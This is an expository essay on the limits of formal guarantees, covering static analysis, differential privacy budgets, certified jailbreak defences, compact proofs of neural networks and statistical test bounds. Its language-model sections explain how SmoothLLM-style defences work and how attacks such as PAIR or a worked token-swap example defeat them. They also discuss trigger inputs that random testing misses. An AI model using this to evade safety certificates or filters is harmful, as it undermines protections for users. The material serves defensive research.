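Astrée shows that a sound analyser can be precise. It proves that a C program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved this in 2003 for the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, analysing its 132,000 lines in 80 minutes with no false alarms. In a program with 100,000 operations that could fail, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would give engineers 1,000 false warnings to investigate.

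The drawback is that Astrée only accepts programs that do not use recursion (functions that call themselves) or request memory while running. Many control programs meet these conditions anyway.

The developers also built in knowledge of control software, which uses many digital filters. In one of their examples, a filter computes each output from recent inputs plus 1.5 times the last output minus 0.7 times the one before. Plain intervals don't track how the two earlier outputs are related, so the wrapping effect would eventually make the computed range grow by about 87% per step. Astrée proves that the output stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05, even with rounding.

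Removing the false alarms still takes work. Souyris and Delmas, both Airbus engineers, write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that Astrée initially produces a small number, which they must then reduce to zero. Aircraft makers also have less freedom to relax soundness. The avionics standard DO-333, which Chapman quotes in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, counts an analysis as formal only if it never reports a false property as true.

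### A true theorem with a weak parameter

In differential privacy, developers can weaken a guarantee until it is nearly useless without ever making it false. The method adds random noise to statistics, or to the training of a model, so that outsiders can learn little about any one person. Take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record. For every set *S* of possible outputs, the method must satisfy

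Pr[output from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from *D*′ is in *S*] + δ.

The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The privacy parameter ε, often called the budget, determines how strong the guarantee is. A larger ε permits less noise, so the results are more accurate but the protection is weaker.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain person's record is in the data. Let *f* be the attacker's false-positive rate, the chance of answering "yes" when the record is absent, and *t* the true-positive rate, the chance of answering "yes" when it is present. Neglecting δ and applying the definition to both possible answers gives two limits:

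*t* ≤ e^ε × *f*  and  *t* ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − *f*).

For an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the stricter of the two limits is:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

With ε = 2, this attacker can detect fewer than 1% of the people in the data. With ε = 10, the theorem is still true, but it rules out only attackers who detect more than 99.995% of them.

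In *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, Khavkin and Toch (2025) compared the values of ε that organisations and researchers use. The median was 0.1 in academic papers, 2.7 in commercial systems and 5.8 in government and non-profit systems. At the same false-positive rate, the medians for the two groups of deployed systems correspond to limits of about 1.5% and 33%. They found no justification for the chosen value in 25% of the commercial deployments and 59% of the academic papers.

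These medians are hard to compare because ε may cover a person's whole record, one day of activity or a single event. Khavkin and Toch list ε = 8 for Apple's keyboard suggestions, the value for one typing event. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Damien Desfontaines lists 16 for the same feature because a phone may send two events a day. LinkedIn's system for marketers uses 0.15 per query, but an analyst's monthly allowance adds up to 34.9.

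Some developers openly defend large values of ε. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) uses ε ≈ 13.4 for a medical model and calls this a deliberate trade-off, because values below 1 typically reduce such a model to random guessing. It describes the range from 10 to 15 as widely accepted, but experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) disagreed about acceptable values. Five favoured values of at most 4, and one called anything above 10 "basically no privacy", but another accepted up to 20 for data with many variables.

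The main defence is that real attacks recover much less than the theorem allows. The theorem covers an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every other record in the dataset. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) models an attacker who is not certain of any record. This attacker cannot easily tell whether the output reflects the target's record or someone else's. Desfontaines, in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, writes that the reported ε often overstates the privacy loss, because it is an upper limit that better mathematics may lower. Desfontaines also reports that practical attacks have done surprisingly badly even when ε is large, though the data are limited and researchers don't fully understand why.

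Other researchers are less reassured. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested attacks on models trained with differential privacy and warned that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that developers who use weak guarantees must measure leakage afterwards. That seems right, because at ε = 10 most of the evidence that people are protected comes from failed attacks, and a better attack could overturn it.

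Desfontaines's best argument is that organisations that reject a large ε usually publish the data anyway, with improvised protections that have no proven limit on privacy loss. If someone later finds an attack on a differentially private system, its operators can lower ε until the theorem gives real protection, whereas an improvised method may need a complete redesign.

The US government has since restricted the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to techniques from the early 1970s, in an order of June 4, 2026 that Dwork (2026) describes in *An American privacy emergency*. The order, which Desfontaines quotes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, bans added noise from all the agencies' statistical products and gives preference to coarser categories. Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, expects less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection,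 or both.

### Language-model certificates that assume how attacks behave

Nobody can use a sound verifier to prove that no jailbreak will work on a large language model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers have instead proved guarantees that depend on assumptions about the attack.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) is the best-known example. Many jailbreaks add a strange string of characters, called a suffix, to the request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate gives the probability that this defeats the attack, assuming the prompt is "*k*-unstable", meaning that changing *k* or more characters of the suffix always makes the jailbreak fail.

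Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with seven billion weights each, starting from 500 malicious prompts. Changing more characters made the attacks succeed less often, but the success rate did not drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve for the success rate after *k* changes is

0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. They conclude that the original assumption rarely holds.

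Their replacement certificate allows the attack a small success rate. For example, a developer who tolerates a 5% success rate can read off the fitted curve that changing six characters is enough, and ten copies then typically give a certified defence rate of at least 95%. The curve applies only to the model and attack used to fit it. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request to sound innocent, survives character changes much better.

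The measured success rate is also an average over many attack prompts, but the certificate needs a limit for the particular prompt it covers. Suppose the average is 5%. If every prompt works on 5% of its altered copies, a majority vote among ten copies fails about three times in a million. But if 5% of the prompts work on all their copies, the vote fails every time for those prompts, and an attacker who can try many prompts will find them.

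Kumarappan and Mehrotra state their assumptions clearly. Cheng, Yang and colleagues are less careful in a more recent paper, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026). They promise a "deterministic certificate of safety" in the abstract. Their method hides random parts of the user's text and takes a vote over many samples. They explain in the body of the paper that the vote shares are estimates, typically at 99.9% confidence, and that the attacker cannot change the system prompt or the formatting around the user's text. These conditions are normal for randomized smoothing, but the certificate is not deterministic.

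The condition printed in their algorithm is also too weak. Let *P*₀ be the chance that a random sample contains none of the tokens the attacker changed. The attack can move up to 1 − *P*₀ of the vote share from the winner to the rival, so a certificate is safe only if the winner leads by more than 2 × (1 − *P*₀). The algorithm requires only a lead of more than 1 − 2*P*₀.

A three-token prompt can produce a false certificate. Suppose each sample shows the model one token, and two of the tokens lead to refusal while the third leads to compliance, so refusal leads by one third. If the attacker may change one token, *P*₀ is two thirds and the printed threshold is −1/3, so the algorithm certifies the refusal. But the attacker can reverse the vote by changing one of the two refusal tokens. This looks like a mistake in the formula rather than a deliberate relaxation.

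Other papers state the condition in the theorem. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a gate that should release an answer only if source documents support it. The gate's soundness proof explicitly assumes that two unproved components work correctly, one that splits the answer into claims and one that checks whether a text supports a claim. If that check is wrong, a false claim can pass with a valid certificate, but a reader of the theorem knows where to look for the mistake.

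### Shorter proofs, and estimates without proof

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied how much weaker a proof about a neural network becomes as it gets shorter. They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million inputs. The longest proof runs the network on all of them and gives its exact accuracy. Shorter "compact proofs" cover many inputs at once by using an explanation of how the network works, for instance that it attends most to the largest number.

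The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, though a more faithful explanation of the network made the bounds tighter. The team gave up tightness to save computation, but all the bounds are sound.

Much of the looseness came from small errors with no pattern the explanation could use. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof that has no information about the directions must allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 1.

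Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied compact proofs to networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times as fast as checking every input. The researchers could not get a non-vacuous bound from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which showed how incomplete those explanations were.

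The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, openly gives up proof. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a connection. In the example with 100 small effects, such an argument would put the typical error at about 0.1. If someone then showed that the effects tend to point the same way, the estimate would rise. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and ARC does not present it as a bound.

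ARC hopes that heuristic explanations of a network will help estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests. Results so far are modest. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Extrapolating from the network's internal values worked better than plain random sampling, but worse than a method that searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

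### What readers are told

The cases can be sorted by where a reader would learn that the guarantee is weaker than it might seem:

| Where the weakness appears | Cases | Evidence for this label |
|---|---|---|
| In the main claim or theorem | SmoothLLM, proof-carrying certificates, proxy certificates, heuristic explanations | The statement itself includes the assumption or error rate, or makes clear that it is only an estimate |
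| Only in the details | Many program analyses, Cheng and colleagues' sampling | Livshits and colleagues' judgement as experts, and a comparison of Cheng and colleagues' abstract with their algorithm |
| Not in the public documents | The exact ε for several products | Desfontaines's search of the public documents |

The last row includes Google's system for smarter text selection on Android phones. Google gives its ε only as "in the hundreds", which makes the worst-case limit meaningless, and does not report whether this covers a person or an event. Google also used differentially private synthetic data to train a safety classifier that controls the output of a language model on phones, but did not report the privacy parameters. Missing information does not prove that anyone meant to hide it. Omissions that nobody mentions are hard to find, so the number of undisclosed cases is unknown.

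Publishing the details lets outsiders find mistakes. A project that shares data from electricity meters reported a privacy parameter of 0.843. Because the paper included the calculation, Desfontaines could see that the formula was wrong and that the correct value was 4.72, or 6.8 if one of the paper's assumptions about sampling fails.

Privacy researchers are trying to make such disclosure routine. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public registry, which the US standards institute NIST has proposed to host. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) says that ε is not enough, because the guarantee also depends on whose data or which event it protects and where the noise is added. The registry sorts entries into tiers, but OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* notes that a tier reflects how much information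 an organisation disclosed, not how good its protection is.

### When a relaxed guarantee is worth having

The strongest argument for relaxing soundness is that a sound analysis often guarantees nothing. For a large JavaScript program, it may be unable to rule out any behaviour, while an unsound analysis can find real bugs. Livshits and colleagues point out that most users of program analysis can tolerate some missed behaviour. They mention TypeScript, a popular language whose type system is unsound but very useful in large projects.

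This argument is weaker when someone uses the tool to show that a program is safe. A bug finder that skips part of the code is still useful for the bugs it finds, but if it finds none, the skipped code may still contain some. The user then needs to know how much of the program the tool skipped. The Android tools skipped more than half of the code that ran.

It is weaker still against an attacker, who can look for whatever the developers left out. The Android malware Scylla starts its malicious code through a scheduling feature of the operating system, which many analysers do not follow. Only 4 of the 13 tools in Samhi and colleagues' study could reach the point where the attack begins. An attacker facing a SmoothLLM certificate fitted to fragile suffixes can similarly switch to PAIR. Developers who expect such attackers need to test the omitted cases directly and repeat the tests when new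 attacks appear.

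## Whether a proved bound tells more than testing

A developer who cannot get a useful sound guarantee can still test, and for many claims testing is the better choice. A test on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that nobody used to build or choose the model, also yields a proved bound. That bound covers the model that will run, and it does not loosen for larger or more complex models.

### Fifty errors in a thousand

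Suppose a content filter makes 50 errors on 1,000 held-out messages. If its true error rate were 6.3%, a sample with 50 or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time, and at higher rates it would be rarer still. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 6.3%. This is the same binomial calculation that Lin and Bansal apply to failed simulations, with δ as the permitted chance of being wrong (here 5%). Many papers use simpler formulas that give looser limits:

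| Method | Limit for 50 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial calculation, held-out data | 6.3% |
| Chernoff bound, held-out data | 6.9% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, held-out data | 8.9% |
| PAC-Bayes bound, training data, 80-bit update | 17% |

The last row is for a model as simple as Lamb and colleagues' smallest safety judge, and it uses the same sharper inequality they use.

Choosing among models costs little. If a developer trains 100 versions of the filter, tests them all on the same 1,000 messages and deploys the best, dividing δ by 100 keeps the guarantee valid. With 50 errors, the limit rises from 6.3% to about 7.7%. (This no longer works if the developer keeps adjusting the versions in response to the test results.)

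Held-out data also give a much tighter bound on CIFAR-10 than the surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues. Their best bound for an unmodified classifier with a test error of 5.84% was 17.36%, at 99% confidence. A test on 10,000 labelled images with that error rate gives a limit of about 6.4%, though the surrogate method has the advantage of needing no fresh labels.

### Two direct comparisons

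Holding out data for testing leaves the model fewer examples to learn from, which matters when examples are scarce. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, examined this case with simple artificial classification problems of 30 examples each. To compare the bounds at their best, they used 80,000 practice problems to train a separate learning algorithm for each bound.

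On new problems, the exact test bound gave the tightest guarantees, using 12 examples for training and 18 for the test. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test bound. They were looser than the exact test bound partly because of how theorists prove them. If the posterior equals the prior, nothing has been learned from the data and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes a kind of test bound. Foong and colleagues show that the standard proof cannot then give a tighter bound than the Chernoff formula. With one error in 18 examples and 90% confidence, that formula gives an upper limit of 24% on the error rate, and the exact calculation gives 20%.

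But the classifiers with the tightest guarantees had about double the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifiers, which had learned from all 30 examples. A developer who picked the method with the tightest guarantee would have deployed the less accurate classifier.

Lamb and colleagues made a similar comparison for their safety judges, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. With very little held out, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter than the test bounds by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation, the two small datasets. The test bounds became the tighter of the two when around 10% of the data was held out on these datasets and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound differed by at most three points.

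Lamb and colleagues describe the 10% as a substantial share of the data. It is about 79 examples on Egida and 134 on OpenAI Moderation, and most developers could probably label that many. They also used the Chernoff formula for the test bounds, so the exact calculation would have favoured testing a little more.

Testing can also certify a more accurate judge than the proved bound does. On Egida, the standard LoRA version of Llama Guard 3 8B had a vacuous certificate but a test error of 11.2%, compared with 14.3% for the LoRA-GT version. If the LoRA judge made 22 errors on 200 fresh examples, the exact calculation would give an upper bound of about 15% on its error, far below LoRA-GT's certified 38.2%.

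### Does the complexity term explain anything?

Lamb and colleagues defend PAC-Bayes bounds by arguing that a developer can use every example for both training and certification, and that a test bound doesn't explain why a model generalizes. A test bound gives a thousand-bit update and a million-bit update the same guarantee if they make the same number of errors, whereas the PAC-Bayes certificates get tighter as the updates get shorter.

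The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the formula for the certificate includes description length, so the two would be related however the judges performed. In all 20 combinations of judge and dataset, the standard LoRA version had by far the longest description, yet it made the fewest classification errors on test data. (Lamb and colleagues report LoRA at its lowest test error, which makes it look slightly better than it is.) This result is consistent with the theory, which limits the gap between training error and true error. A complex judge can have a larger gap and still make fewer mistakes, but a developer choosing a judge mostly cares about the mistakes.

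One experiment by Lamb and colleagues bears on the first argument. For the smaller Llama Guard judge, they chose among nine LoRA-GT settings in two ways. They either picked the setting with the tightest certificate, or trained on 90% of the data and picked the setting with the fewest errors on the remaining 10%. Average test error was 21.7% using certificates and 20.9% using held-out data. On Egida, the smallest dataset, where saving examples should matter most, the errors were 20.4% and 16.8%. The difference may be chance, since the comparison covers one judge on four datasets, but there is no sign that holding out data did harm.

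### Three billion trials without a failure

Testing becomes weak when the permitted failure rate is tiny. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% limit of about

3/*n*.

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion trials, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed.

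Some engineers do need such limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, one critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a flight program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

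Engineers had hoped to shorten this testing with reliability growth models, which use the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six programs. For one of them, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers can apparently gain confidence in the repaired program only by running it for a long time again.

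Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. They note that real-time control systems are seldom like this, since a flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second.

Testing driverless cars for safety has the same problem, because deaths are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fully autonomous fleet would need to drive. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same 100 cars 8.8 billion miles,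 or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without any could be enough to show that the cars are no worse on those measures.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles take 14 years and the 275 million miles take about five months. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large is probably already carrying the public, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy.

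### What prior belief can add

A Bayesian assessor can combine test results with earlier evidence, such as a record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show how little this helps an assessor who starts out ignorant. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

The chance of surviving another period as long as the test is therefore one half, so claiming a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. Stronger prior beliefs shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing essentially has to believe that figure beforehand.

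Conservative Bayesian methods, which Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 2011, require less of the assessor, who states only one limited belief. The calculation uses the worst prior compatible with that belief. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults. The worst prior puts the other 10% on a failure rate of about 1/*n*, which is low enough that *n* trials may produce no failure but high enough to matter afterwards. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the next trial fails is at most about 0.04/*n*.

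On this calculation, about 40 million failure-free trials would bring the chance of failure on the next trial down to one in a billion. An assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely would need a billion trials. But the result covers only the next trial. If the program contains a very rare fault, the trials will probably miss it, so the chance of a failure at some point in a long service life can still be close to 10%. The assumed 90% chance that the program has no faults also needs its own evidence.

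Another approach is to change the system, and Littlewood and Rushby consider pairing a complex program with a backup so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose the complex program fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. Even if a faulty backup fails whenever the complex program does, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million, provided that the doubts about the two programs are independent. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls this calculation "pure arithmetic". Testing can support the one-in-10,000 figure, and a proof is a natural source of evidence for the 1% figure.

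### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A language model can pass a test of a thousand prompts and then answer billions in use. If 900 prompts produce no harmful response, the limit of 3/*n* still permits about 300 harmful responses to the next 90,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by getting more information from each prompt.

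A model gives varying responses to the same prompt, so a prompt that it refuses today may work on the ten-thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, the elicitation probability, for every prompt in the test, then extrapolate the highest values:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
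4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* for the worst prompt by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The factor is two thirds, so the forecast is that the worst of 10,000 prompts succeeds about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

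Jones and colleagues tested this with AI-generated requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low in 72% of cases.

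Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment with full responses, the method was right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

These are estimates without confidence limits, so they cannot replace a bound. Extreme-value theory gives reason to expect a straight line, but ten prompts from a small test may not lie on it yet. The largest deployments in the experiments had 100,000 prompts or, for one measure, 500,000 drawn with repetition, far below the billions that Jones and colleagues want to forecast. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it.

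### Inputs that someone chooses

Results from held-out tests and PAC-Bayes bounds also hold only for inputs like those in the sample, and an attacker can choose different ones. For example, a model might misbehave only when a prompt contains one particular 20-digit number. Three billion random prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate, one in a billion, is correct for random prompts. But anyone who knows the number can make the model fail every time. Developers can search for such inputs instead of sampling, but Jones and colleagues warn that they may search in the wrong place or stop too early.

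The main reason to want a worst-case proof is that it does not depend on how often each input occurs. A sound proof for every input in a defined set still holds if conditions change or an attacker chooses the input, as long as the input stays in the set. The proofs for the 123 software libraries are of this kind.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may itself contain an error and, like Hatfield-Dodds, that its model of the world may not match reality. Machine-checked proofs have greatly reduced the risk of errors in the proof since 1993, but not the risk that the model is wrong.

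Robustness researchers already combine proof with sampling, although they rarely describe it that way in their papers. They prove robustness for one image at a time and measure certified accuracy on a sample of images. If a verifier certifies 651 of 1,000 correctly labelled test images, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it would certify at least about 63% of new images from the same source.

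### Which method suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable method | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model's average error is below a few per cent | Held-out test with the exact binomial limit | Hundreds or thousands of fresh labelled examples, and future inputs like them |
| The same, when training needs every labelled example | PAC-Bayes bound | A model with a very short description, which may make more errors |
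| The same, with few labels but many unlabelled inputs | Bound through a surrogate | A simple model that nearly always agrees with the deployed one |
| Failures are rarer than one in a million | About three million trials without a failure | Cheap trials, automatic checking and an unchanged system |
| Failures are rarer than one in a billion hours | Proof or a very simple backup, combined with testing | Evidence that the proof's assumptions hold or that the backup has no faults |
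| Harmful responses will probably appear after a certain number of prompts | Forecast from elicitation probabilities | A stable pattern among the worst prompts, and no adaptive attackers |
| No input in a defined set causes a failure, even if an attacker chooses it | Sound worst-case proof | The right specification, and a system that behaves as the proof describes |
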